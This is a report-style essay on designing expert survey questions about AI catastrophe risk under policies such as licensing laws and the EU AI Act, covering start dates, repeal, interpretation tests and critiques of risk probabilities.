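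People who expect very fast AI progress often think most of the danger will come in the next few years, after which humanity will either have lost control of AI or learned to manage it. To represent this view, suppose the hazard is 1% a year from 2027 to 2030 and 0.04% a year after that. The total risk without a law is still 4.7%.

| When the law halves the hazard | Total risk if spread evenly | Total risk if mostly early |
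|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| From 2028 onward | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| From 2031 onward | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| From 2045 onward | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Only from 2032 to 2036 | 4.2% | 4.6% |

Delaying the law from 2028 to 2031 reduces its benefit by about an eighth if the risk is spread evenly over time, but by almost four fifths if most of the risk comes early. Two people can therefore forecast the same total risk without the law, agree that the law would halve the risk while it applied, and still disagree about whether a law starting in 2031 would help much.

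A late start date can also make a law look better than it is. If the harm is human extinction, Congress can adopt a law in 2045 only if people are still alive then. A respondent who reasons this way will count only the risk from 2045 to 2050, which is 1.2% at the original hazard. Even a useless law would then seem to cut the risk from 4.7% to 1.2%. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias. Whoever writes the question can avoid it by having Congress adopt the law now with a start date in 2045, since adoption now doesn't imply that anyone survives until 2045.

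### Europe's moving start dates

The European Union's AI Act shows how far apart these dates can be. The Council of the EU gave its final approval in May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first rules didn't apply until six months later. An EU law can therefore be "in force" before anyone has to obey it. A condition that uses the phrase needs to name the rules that apply.

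The EU has since moved some of the dates. The table compares the original schedule with the one in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
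| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes without consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the problems partly to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. Negotiators had agreed on the new dates in May, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. A respondent asked in June to assume "existing EU law" could therefore have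 expected those rules to start in August, as the statute still required, or 16 months later, as negotiators had agreed.

The dates that didn't move may matter more for forecasts of catastrophe. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but for the first year the European Commission could not fine them for not doing so. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says it can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It adds that the Commission's AI Office spent that first year in technical talks with developers and still prefers talks to penalties. A forecaster would date the policy from 2025 if they think the talks were enough to change developers' behaviour, or from 2026 if they think the threat of fines was needed.

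A policy can also start at different times for different models. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reports that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This delay probably matters little for frontier risk, because those models will be far behind the best ones by then. An exemption would matter more in a licensing law if it covered every model trained before the law's start date, because developers would have a reason to finish their most dangerous training runs early.

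### An American bill with an 18-month wait

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) is at a much earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released the text on 2 December, but only as a discussion draft, so the bill has not yet reached the first of the four dates.

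If Congress passes the bill, its parts will take effect at different times. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models, while most other measures, including safety standards and government testing inside AI companies, would take effect after 18 months. Someone who considers the emergency power the most valuable part would date the law's start from enactment, while someone who puts more faith in routine testing would date it from 18 months later.

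If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, most measures would start on 1 January 2029. The biorisk study by Williams and colleagues counted only epidemics in 2028. The delayed measures could not directly affect the harm counted in a question covering that year. Companies might start preparing early, but respondents would have to make that assumption themselves.

How much an 18-month delay adds to the total risk through 2050 depends on when the danger comes. If the delayed measures would halve the hazard, the delay adds 0.15 percentage points (about 6% of the law's benefit) when the risk is spread evenly, and 0.73 points (about a third of the benefit) when most of it comes early. Hashim calls 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI, and that argument depends on most of the risk coming early.

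### A capability that arrived early

The danger can also arrive earlier or later than expected, which can make a question with fixed dates obsolete even if the law keeps to its schedule. Williams and colleagues asked how the risk of an epidemic in 2028 would change if AI achieved certain test results in the first quarter of 2026. In one of these scenarios, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. That was about two months after the survey closed and nine months before the earliest date in the question.

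A legislature that relied on those forecasts might have scheduled a DNA screening law for January 2030, expecting it to start before AI reached that level. AI reached it in April 2025, almost five years before the law would have started, so the law would not have had the lead the legislature intended. The dangerous period did not necessarily begin then, because a model can do well on a troubleshooting test without being able to guide a novice through building a virus.

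The early date also makes the answers harder to interpret. Participants who expected the result in 2035 had to imagine it happening in early 2026. Some may have inferred that AI in general was progressing about a decade faster than they had thought, and that by 2028 it could do far more than troubleshoot experiments. Others may have just added this one skill to the AI they already expected. The median expert's forecast of 1.5% could combine both kinds of answer. The first interpretation fits what happened better, because o3 is a general-purpose model that wasn't built for virology.

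### Tying the start to a milestone

A survey can avoid some of these problems by tying the law's start date to an AI capability: "Licensing starts one year after an AI model first matches the best virologists on this test." The law then starts at the same point relative to the danger, whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

Suppose two forecasters both expect four dangerous years, each with a hazard of 1%, and a hazard of 0.04% in every other year. One expects the dangerous years to be 2027 to 2030, and the other expects 2041 to 2044. If a law halves the hazard from 2032 onward, they put the total risk by 2050 at 4.3% and 2.5%, although they agree on how well the law works. If the law instead starts one year after the dangerous period begins, they put it at 2.9% and 3.1%. Defining the law's start relative to the dangerous period removes most of the gap between their estimates, which came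 only from their disagreement about how fast AI will develop.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to a milestone, its own confirmation that standards or other compliance tools were available. The rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after that confirmation and to AI inside products 12 months after it, with final deadlines in case the tools never came, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

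They had some reason to be wary, because the bodies writing the standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Under the Commission's plan, the start of the rules would have depended partly on organisations that were already late. A capability milestone has a similar weakness if developers run the tests, because a company that wants to delay a licensing law could avoid testing its best model or keep the results private. A survey question can include the assumption that an independent laboratory tests every frontier model within a month of training.

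The Commission's final deadlines are worth copying. Without one, respondents who think AI won't reach the milestone before 2050 have to evaluate a law they don't expect to start before 2050. If the law starts "one year after the milestone or on 1 January 2035, whichever comes first", they can evaluate its effects from 2035. The designer also has to check that no model has already passed the test. For the virology test, this would have meant checking again two months after the survey closed.

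A question could also measure the horizon from the milestone, for example by counting catastrophes in the five years after it. Forecasters with different expectations about AI progress would then be considering the same stage of AI development. But if a policy delayed the milestone by ten years, the count would leave out the benefit of that delay. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, so a question about that bill should keep a calendar horizon.

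### Asking again

Researchers can also repeat a question when a law changes or when AI reaches the capability described in the question. This would have suited the biorisk study well, since one of its hypothetical conditions came true within months. Repeating a question costs more money and takes more of the experts' time, and researchers have to compare the new answers carefully with the old ones.

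Forecasts with a fixed end date change between rounds partly because less time remains. With a constant hazard of 0.2% a year and a horizon of 2050, the risk is 4.7% at the start of 2027 but 4.5% a year later if nothing has happened. A reader could mistake that drop for growing optimism. Asking about "the next 24 years" in each round avoids the drop, though the rounds then cover slightly different years.

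The law may also have changed. If a survey had asked about the EU's high-risk rules in 2025 and again in August 2026, respondents might have expected less benefit the second time only because the rules would start later. If the question includes the schedule and the date when it was correct, readers can see that the policy itself has changed, not only respondents' opinion of it.

### Whether later governments keep the law

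Few questions specify how long a policy lasts, although forecasts to 2050 span several changes of government. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of its measures would start in January 2029, the month the next US president takes office. A new president may soon order a rewrite, as President Trump did with the DNA screening framework.

Some laws also have expiry dates for particular clauses. The Great American AI Act, a draft US bill, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A respondent forecasting risk up to 2050 under that bill would have to consider what the states might do after the three years, even if the rest of the law stayed in force.

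Repeal can remove much of a law's benefit. Suppose a law halves the hazard from 2028, but each year after that there is a 10% chance that a government repeals it for good. If the risk is spread evenly, the law lowers total risk by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if it could not be repealed. If most of the risk comes early, the law lowers the total by 1.4 points instead of 1.8, because it will probably still be in force during the riskiest years. Forecasters who expect very fast AI progress therefore have less reason to worry about repeal than about a late start.

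Survey designers can ask forecasters to assume that the law stays in force until the forecast horizon, so that the answers estimate what a lasting law would achieve. A legislator who can't bind future governments will also want to know how likely repeal is, which the designers can ask in a separate question.

These examples assume that the hazard returns to its old level after repeal, but companies that had delayed dangerous training runs might start them all at once. Suppose a law halves the hazard from 2032 to 2036, after which it rises to 0.3% a year for five years. With a horizon of 2036, the law appears to reduce the total risk from 2.0% to 1.5%. With a horizon of 2041, the total is 3.0% with or without the law. A question about a temporary policy therefore needs a horizon well after the policy ends.

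## Testing whether respondents answered the same question

A survey designer can specify a law's dates, scope and enforcement and still not know what respondents pictured when they answered. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly with questions about everyday things such as furniture and jobs.

### Floor lamps and cigarettes

In traditional interviewing, the interviewer reads each question as written and refuses to explain it, so that everyone hears the same words. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) compared this method with four looser ones. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 109 people and asked 12 questions from government surveys. Respondents answered about fictional people, using receipts, floor plans and job descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers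 under the official definitions.

Half of the cases were straightforward, such as a receipt for an end table and a question about buying household furniture. The other half were complicated, such as a receipt for a floor lamp, which the government doesn't count as furniture. Respondents almost always got the straightforward cases right, whatever the interviewer did. The table shows the results for the complicated cases, taken from Conrad and Schober's 2005 review, *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, and the median length of the interviews.

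| What interviewers could do | Correct answers in complicated cases | Length in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Explain nothing | 28% | 3.4 |
| Read out the definition if asked | 59% | 7.8 |
| Explain in their own words if asked | 55% | 7.4 |
| Read out the definition whenever it seemed useful | 66% | 7.6 |
| Explain in their own words whenever it seemed useful | 87% | 11.5 |

The researchers had made half of the cases difficult on purpose, so the 28% figure is weak evidence of how often people misunderstand questions about their own lives. Conrad and Schober (2000) tested that in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* by interviewing 227 people across the United States twice, about a week apart. Everyone's first interview followed the strict method. In the second, interviewers used the strict method again with 118 people and explained terms freely to the other 109.

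Answers changed 11% of the time when people heard the same unexplained question again, and 22% of the time when the interviewer explained it. Respondents who said they had bought something also listed their purchases. Without explanations, only 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions in each interview. With explanations, 95% did. For example, many people had counted petrol or a rented truck as moving expenses, although the question was meant to cover only fees paid to professional movers.

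Respondents who heard the strict wording twice gave the same answer 89% of the time, yet more than two fifths of the purchases they listed didn't fit the definitions. People can misread a question in the same way every time, so stable answers in a repeated forecasting survey don't show that respondents share an interpretation.

Not every misreading changes an answer. Someone who has never smoked anything will correctly answer "no" when asked if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life, however they define a cigarette. In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018) asked 131 people this and other questions about tobacco, asked what they had taken the terms to mean, and then repeated the questions with definitions. Some people had counted cigars or marijuana as cigarettes, and some had left out cigarettes they hadn't bought themselves. After reading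 the definition, 12% changed their answer to the 100-cigarette question. An earlier analysis of 125 of these interviews found that respondents' interpretations differed from the researchers' on at least one point 59% of the time, but only 45% of those differences led to an unreliable answer.

### How far this applies to expert forecasts

Experts have some advantages over people surveyed by phone at home. They know the technical terms, often spend hours on a survey and may have to explain their answers in writing, so the percentages from the interview studies don't apply to them.

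But an interviewer can read out the government's official definition of furniture, while "pragmatic mitigations" and "a binding AI treaty" have no official definition for an expert to know. Expertise might even widen the differences, if a lawyer thinks of a licensing statute and an engineer thinks of meters on data centres. Conrad and Schober also report that people's interpretations of terms vary at least as much in opinion questions as in factual ones.

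A misreading is also more likely to affect a probability than a yes-or-no answer. A smoker who has had 5,000 cigarettes can miscount by thousands and still answer correctly, but a forecaster who pictures a slightly stricter law will usually give a slightly lower risk. A misreading is harmless only when the forecaster considers both versions of the policy equally effective, as with computing thresholds of 10^27 and 1.1 × 10^27 operations.

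Survey designers can't rely on respondents to ask what a term means. In a sample of household interviews where interviewers had encouraged people to ask, respondents did so on only 6 of 165 questions. Conrad and Schober's review describes an online experiment in which people could click on a term to see its definition. People looked up definitions in 23% of the complicated cases when the instructions said only that definitions were available, and in 83% when the instructions said that they needed the definitions to understand the questions correctly. A forecasting survey could easily include the second instruction.

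### Facts that respondents add for themselves

Respondents can understand every word of a condition and still assume facts it doesn't state. To study this, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans that a country would have a nuclear bomb within six months and asked whether they would support using force against it. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't.

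The two texts are information equivalent if a respondent would hold the same beliefs about the background after reading either one. In symbols, B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent, where Z is the version of the text and B is the respondent's beliefs about everything the fact under study can't have affected. To test this, Dafoe and colleagues asked respondents what the country had been like ten years earlier. People who read "democracy" were more likely to think it had been rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. The two groups differed on every background belief tested.

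Dafoe and colleagues then tried three remedies. Telling people that the situation was general, not about any particular country, made no real difference. Specifying the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on religion, race, region or oil. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes power, while in the other the president survives and the country stays a democracy.

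A question in which a random draw decides whether a bill becomes law should state the odds. In another experiment, respondents imagined winning or losing a lottery for a place in their employer's free childcare centre. The two groups still formed different impressions of the company, perhaps because winners assumed it had many places to give away and losers assumed it had few.

In the war experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy under every design, so the added beliefs didn't reverse the conclusion. Such beliefs could reverse it in a question about AI policy. In the earlier example, a licensing law that cuts risk by 40% seems to raise it because Congress usually passes the law after an incident.

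The same kind of test would show whether forecasters treat a policy as observed or imposed. Researchers could give a random half of the panel the condition "with the law" and the other half "without the law", then ask everyone how likely it is that a serious AI incident happened before the vote. In the earlier example, forecasters who treat the law as observed would answer 77% with the law and 9% without it. Forecasters who treat it as imposed would answer 30% in both cases. The law can't have caused anything that happened before it passed, so any gap between the halves comes from what respondents infer from the condition.

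### Separating readings from beliefs

Researchers who know that respondents pictured different laws still need to work out how much of the disagreement this explains. Karger and colleagues faced a similar problem in their economic survey, where they wanted to know whether forecasts differed because people expected different rates of AI progress or different effects from the same progress. They illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters of US economic growth in 2030.

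| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Each growth figure is the middle of a range, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise. The method combines the forecasts and splits their total variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

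total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Forecaster A supplies four fifths of it, so average growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. The same calculation gives 2.24% otherwise. The variance between scenarios is then

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

The total variance is 6.05, and 89% of it lies between scenarios. Most of that, 78% of the total, comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement among forecasters accounts for much less, with 11% coming from the different chances they give to rapid progress and 3% from their different growth forecasts within a scenario. About three quarters of their disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will advance.

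The real experts were very different from this pair. For growth in 2050, disagreement about the chances of the scenarios accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within the same scenario for 26%. For labour force participation in 2050, the figures were 0.4% and 52%. These results are the basis for the Forecasting Research Institute survey's conclusion that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

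Researchers can adapt the method to a policy by replacing the AI scenarios with versions of the law. They ask each respondent the brief question, then the chance of each version if the law passes, and then the risk under each version. The averaging formula for brief questions gives the answer each respondent should have given to the brief question. In this invented example, Carla and Dan consider a licensing law that could be strict or weak.

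| | Chance that the law is strict | Risk if strict | Risk if weak | Average of the two versions | Answer to the brief question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Dan | 25% | 3% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |

Their answers to the brief question are 3 points apart, and the gap has three sources.

- Different readings account for 1.5 points. Carla answered as if the law were certain to be strict, which put her 1 point below her own average. Dan answered as if it were certain to be weak, which put him 0.5 points above his.
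- Different views of politics account for 0.5 points. Carla thinks a strict law is 25 percentage points more likely than Dan does, and on average they think a strict law is 2 points safer than a weak one (0.25 × 2 = 0.5).
- Different views of what the law would do account for 1 point, because Dan's risk is 1 point higher than Carla's under either version.

A reader who saw only the 2% and the 5% would think Carla and Dan disagreed about licensing three times as much as they do. Better wording could remove 1.5 points of the 3-point gap. Evidence about how Congress funds regulators could reduce another part, which is 0.5 points, and evidence about AI could reduce the remaining point.

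The part attributed to how respondents read the question also includes rounding and arithmetic errors, so it is more reliable as an average over many respondents than for any one of them. Respondents' numbers were often inconsistent enough that Karger and colleagues had to exclude them from their calculation. For a given outcome and year, they excluded up to 16% of economists' forecasts, up to 30% of AI experts' and up to 42% of the public's. The brief question also has to come first, because people who have just forecast the two versions separately will know to average them.

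### Tests a survey can run

The easiest test is to ask respondents what they assumed, right after they give their forecast. An open question, such as "What did you assume about how the authorities would enforce the law?", is better than a leading one, such as "Did you assume that inspectors could halt training runs?" Conrad et al., in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, found that leading questions can push people to agree with an interpretation they may not have had, especially if they are younger or less educated. Experts may resist this better, but an open question is no harder to ask. A list of options can follow, and it should include "I averaged over several possibilities" and "I didn't think about it".

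Many surveys already collect written reasons, which researchers can search for the same information. Two people who haven't seen the forecasts can each label every explanation by the baseline, enforcement, countries and dates it mentions, and then compare labels. If respondents who mention strict enforcement also report larger effects, different readings of the question may explain some of the spread. This is weak evidence, because someone who believes in regulation may both expect strict enforcement and think the policy works. Most explanations will also leave out most of these details, and if one doesn't mention China, researchers can't tell whether the respondent included it.

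Random assignment avoids that problem. Researchers randomly give half the panel a brief description and the other half a detailed one, so the two groups of respondents differ only in small ways. Comparing separate surveys is much less reliable. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a shortened version of the economic survey in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey. Both surveys used the same scenarios, but they were run at different times with different economists. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some precedent for randomising the amount of detail, as it replicated three well-known political science experiments at different levels of abstraction.

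Expert panels are small for such a test because forecasts of catastrophe vary so much. If 200 experts are split evenly between the wordings, and one standard deviation in their forecasts is a factor of ten, the typical forecasts in the two halves would have to differ by a factor of about 1.9 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing each person's ratio of risk with the law to risk without it is better, since this cancels out how worried they are about AI in general. If one standard deviation in that ratio is a factor of two, a difference of about 21% would be significant with the same panel.

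Researchers can also repeat the question, as Conrad and Schober did. Half the panel sees the brief question twice, and the other half sees it once without definitions and once with them. Without the first group for comparison, researchers would count ordinary changes of mind as corrected misreadings. In the household survey, this error would have doubled the apparent effect of the explanations, from 11 percentage points to 22.

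Experts in a Delphi study forecast in repeated rounds, and one who moves towards the group may have discovered a misreading, heard a good argument or simply conformed. Sharing the panel's answers in stages would help to separate the first cause from the other two. After the first round, experts would see only what others had assumed about the policy, such as "60% assumed that China has no similar law". The organisers would then settle on one reading and ask for new forecasts in a middle round. Experts would see the others' forecasts and arguments only in the last round. Changes in the middle round would come mostly from different readings, and changes in the last mostly from argument or conformity.

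The organisers should ask respondents about their assumptions again after the last round, because explaining a term may not help. In the smoking study, some clarifications had no effect and some seemed to make people's understanding worse.

### What would favour brief or detailed wording

If each person's answer to the brief question matched the average calculated from their separate forecasts, that would strongly support using a brief description. Carla's and Dan's answers did not match. With a match, the brief question would give a legislator the realistic forecast its defenders promise, with far fewer numbers to fill in.

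If the answers instead clustered around the risk under a single version of the policy, the survey would need to describe each version separately. Researchers could still calculate the realistic forecast for legislators from the chance of each version and the risk under it. The only drawback would be the time experts spend on the extra questions.

Researchers can also compare the spread of the estimated effects under short and detailed descriptions of the law. If the spread is just as wide under the detailed description, respondents disagree about what the law would do. If it is much narrower, the most likely reason is that respondents given the short description pictured different laws. But anchoring on numbers in the detailed description could also narrow the spread, which is why Saeri and colleagues left numbers out of their scenarios. To check for anchoring, researchers can vary a number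 that should hardly matter, for example by giving some respondents an office with 180 inspectors and others one with 220. If the forecasts differ noticeably, respondents are anchoring on the number.

The two results could easily differ from one detail to another. Respondents may average sensibly over how strictly the US would enforce a law, because they have seen it enforce other laws, but think only of the US when they should also consider China. It would then make sense to specify the countries and describe enforcement only briefly.

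### The licensing question, rewritten

The report began with the question "What is the probability that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2050 if frontier AI developers must be licensed?" A version for a legislator about to vote could read as follows.

> Two worlds are identical until 1 July 2027, and by then no AI incident in either has killed more than 100 people. That day, the US Senate holds the final vote on a bill to license frontier AI developers. In World A, the bill passes by one vote and becomes law. In World B, it fails by one vote because a supporter's flight is cancelled, and the United States adopts no licensing law for AI developers before 2051. In World A, from 1 January 2029 to the end of 2050, no developer may train, release or internally use an AI model that took more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, unless it has a federal licence. This applies to companies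 based in the United States and to anyone who trains models there, and it includes models trained before 2029. A licensing office with 200 technical inspectors has access to developers' computing records. It can refuse a licence on safety grounds and halt any training run within a day. Later governments keep the law and fund the office. No other country adopts a licensing law in either world. Otherwise, governments, companies and researchers act as you would expect in that world. They may pass other AI laws, break the licensing law, or speed up or slow down AI progress. For each world, what is the probability that a catastrophe of any kind kills more than 10% of the people then alive, within a five-year period between 1 July 2027 and 31 December 2050?

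Respondents can read the question in a minute or two, and they answer with two numbers. World B is described separately so that they don't imagine a slightly different licensing law there. The cancelled flight explains how the law came about without giving them a reason to think that AI is more dangerous in one world than in the other. Counting catastrophes of any kind means that respondents don't have to judge which deaths AI caused, and it includes any harm the law does by delaying useful research.

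Some of the fixed details limit what a legislator can learn from the answer. It applies only if there has been no deadly incident before the vote, the case in which the law did the least good in the earlier example. It also assumes that China doesn't follow with its own law and that nobody repeals this one. A survey with room for more questions could repeat the question with an incident in June 2027, and again with a Chinese law that starts on the same day. It could also ask separately for the chance of repeal.

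The question deliberately leaves compliance and the pace of AI progress to the respondent, since the law could affect both. The biggest remaining ambiguity is how cautious the office would be. It could refuse half of all applications "on safety grounds" or none, and two forecasters who expect these outcomes are picturing very different laws. Asking respondents what share of applications they expect the office to refuse would reveal the difference. The threshold could also become less suitable over 22 years. One respondent may expect better algorithms to produce dangerous models with far fewer than 10^27 operations, and another may expect computing to become so cheap that thousands of ordinary companies need a licence.

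Researchers can test this wording by showing each half of a panel only one of the worlds and asking how capable the best AI models were on the morning of the vote. If the halves give different answers, the cancelled flight hasn't led respondents to assume the same conditions before the vote.

### Whether such probabilities can inform policy at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object that clear wording can't make answers to this question reliable enough to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify the number to those who doubt it. They see three ways to justify such a number, and think all of them fail for human extinction caused by AI.

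Forecasters can base an estimate of the risk of extinction by AI only on personal judgement backed by a good record. They have no similar past events to draw on, as car insurers do, and no reliable theory like the one astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these numbers are guesses.

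Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions couldn't show who is right about very rare events. For example, one forecaster might always give the true probability, and another might do the same but never go below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with a logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

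That calculation depends on the mix of questions. Given 10,000 events that each have a 0.1% chance, the cautious forecaster would expect 100 to happen, but only about 10 would. Researchers could detect the habit by testing forecasters on many rare events. But such a test answers only part of the objection, because someone who is accurate about rare floods and bank failures may know nothing about extinction by AI.

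The objection is strongest against using a single probability to justify a costly law. Even if all respondents understood the rewritten question, their answers could still be guesses, and agreement among them could reflect shared assumptions. Rewording the question also would not correct any bias in who becomes an AI researcher or forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research attracts people who believe AI can change the world, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction.

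The best reply is that a legislator has to choose anyway, and every choice relies on some view of what the law would do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast of a policy's effect. A reader commented on their essay that if the uncertainty is so great, it should also weaken confidence in that forecast.

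Comparing policies doesn't always require knowing the level of risk, either. Suppose two bills cost the same, and forecasters agree that one would cut the risk by 40% and the other by 20%. The first is the better bill whether the risk without either is 0.1% or 10%. The forecasters still need evidence for those percentages, and the level of risk matters if the better bill costs more, because its extra benefit is a hundred times as large at 10% as at 0.1%. A survey can therefore help policymakers choose between bills with similar costs even when it can't show that either is worth its cost.

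Another reader objected that a baseline with no safety measures at all is hard to imagine, because companies make their AI systems more controllable to meet customer demand. World B avoids this problem because companies there do whatever they would do without a licensing law.

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because such events are common enough to show who forecasts them well. A survey on licensing could include such outcomes, for example how many serious security breaches AI companies will report in 2030 with and without the law. Only the forecast for whichever case happens could be checked, but that would take only a few years. The results wouldn't establish the risk of catastrophe, but they would give a legislator some evidence of which forecasters understand how regulation affects AI companies.
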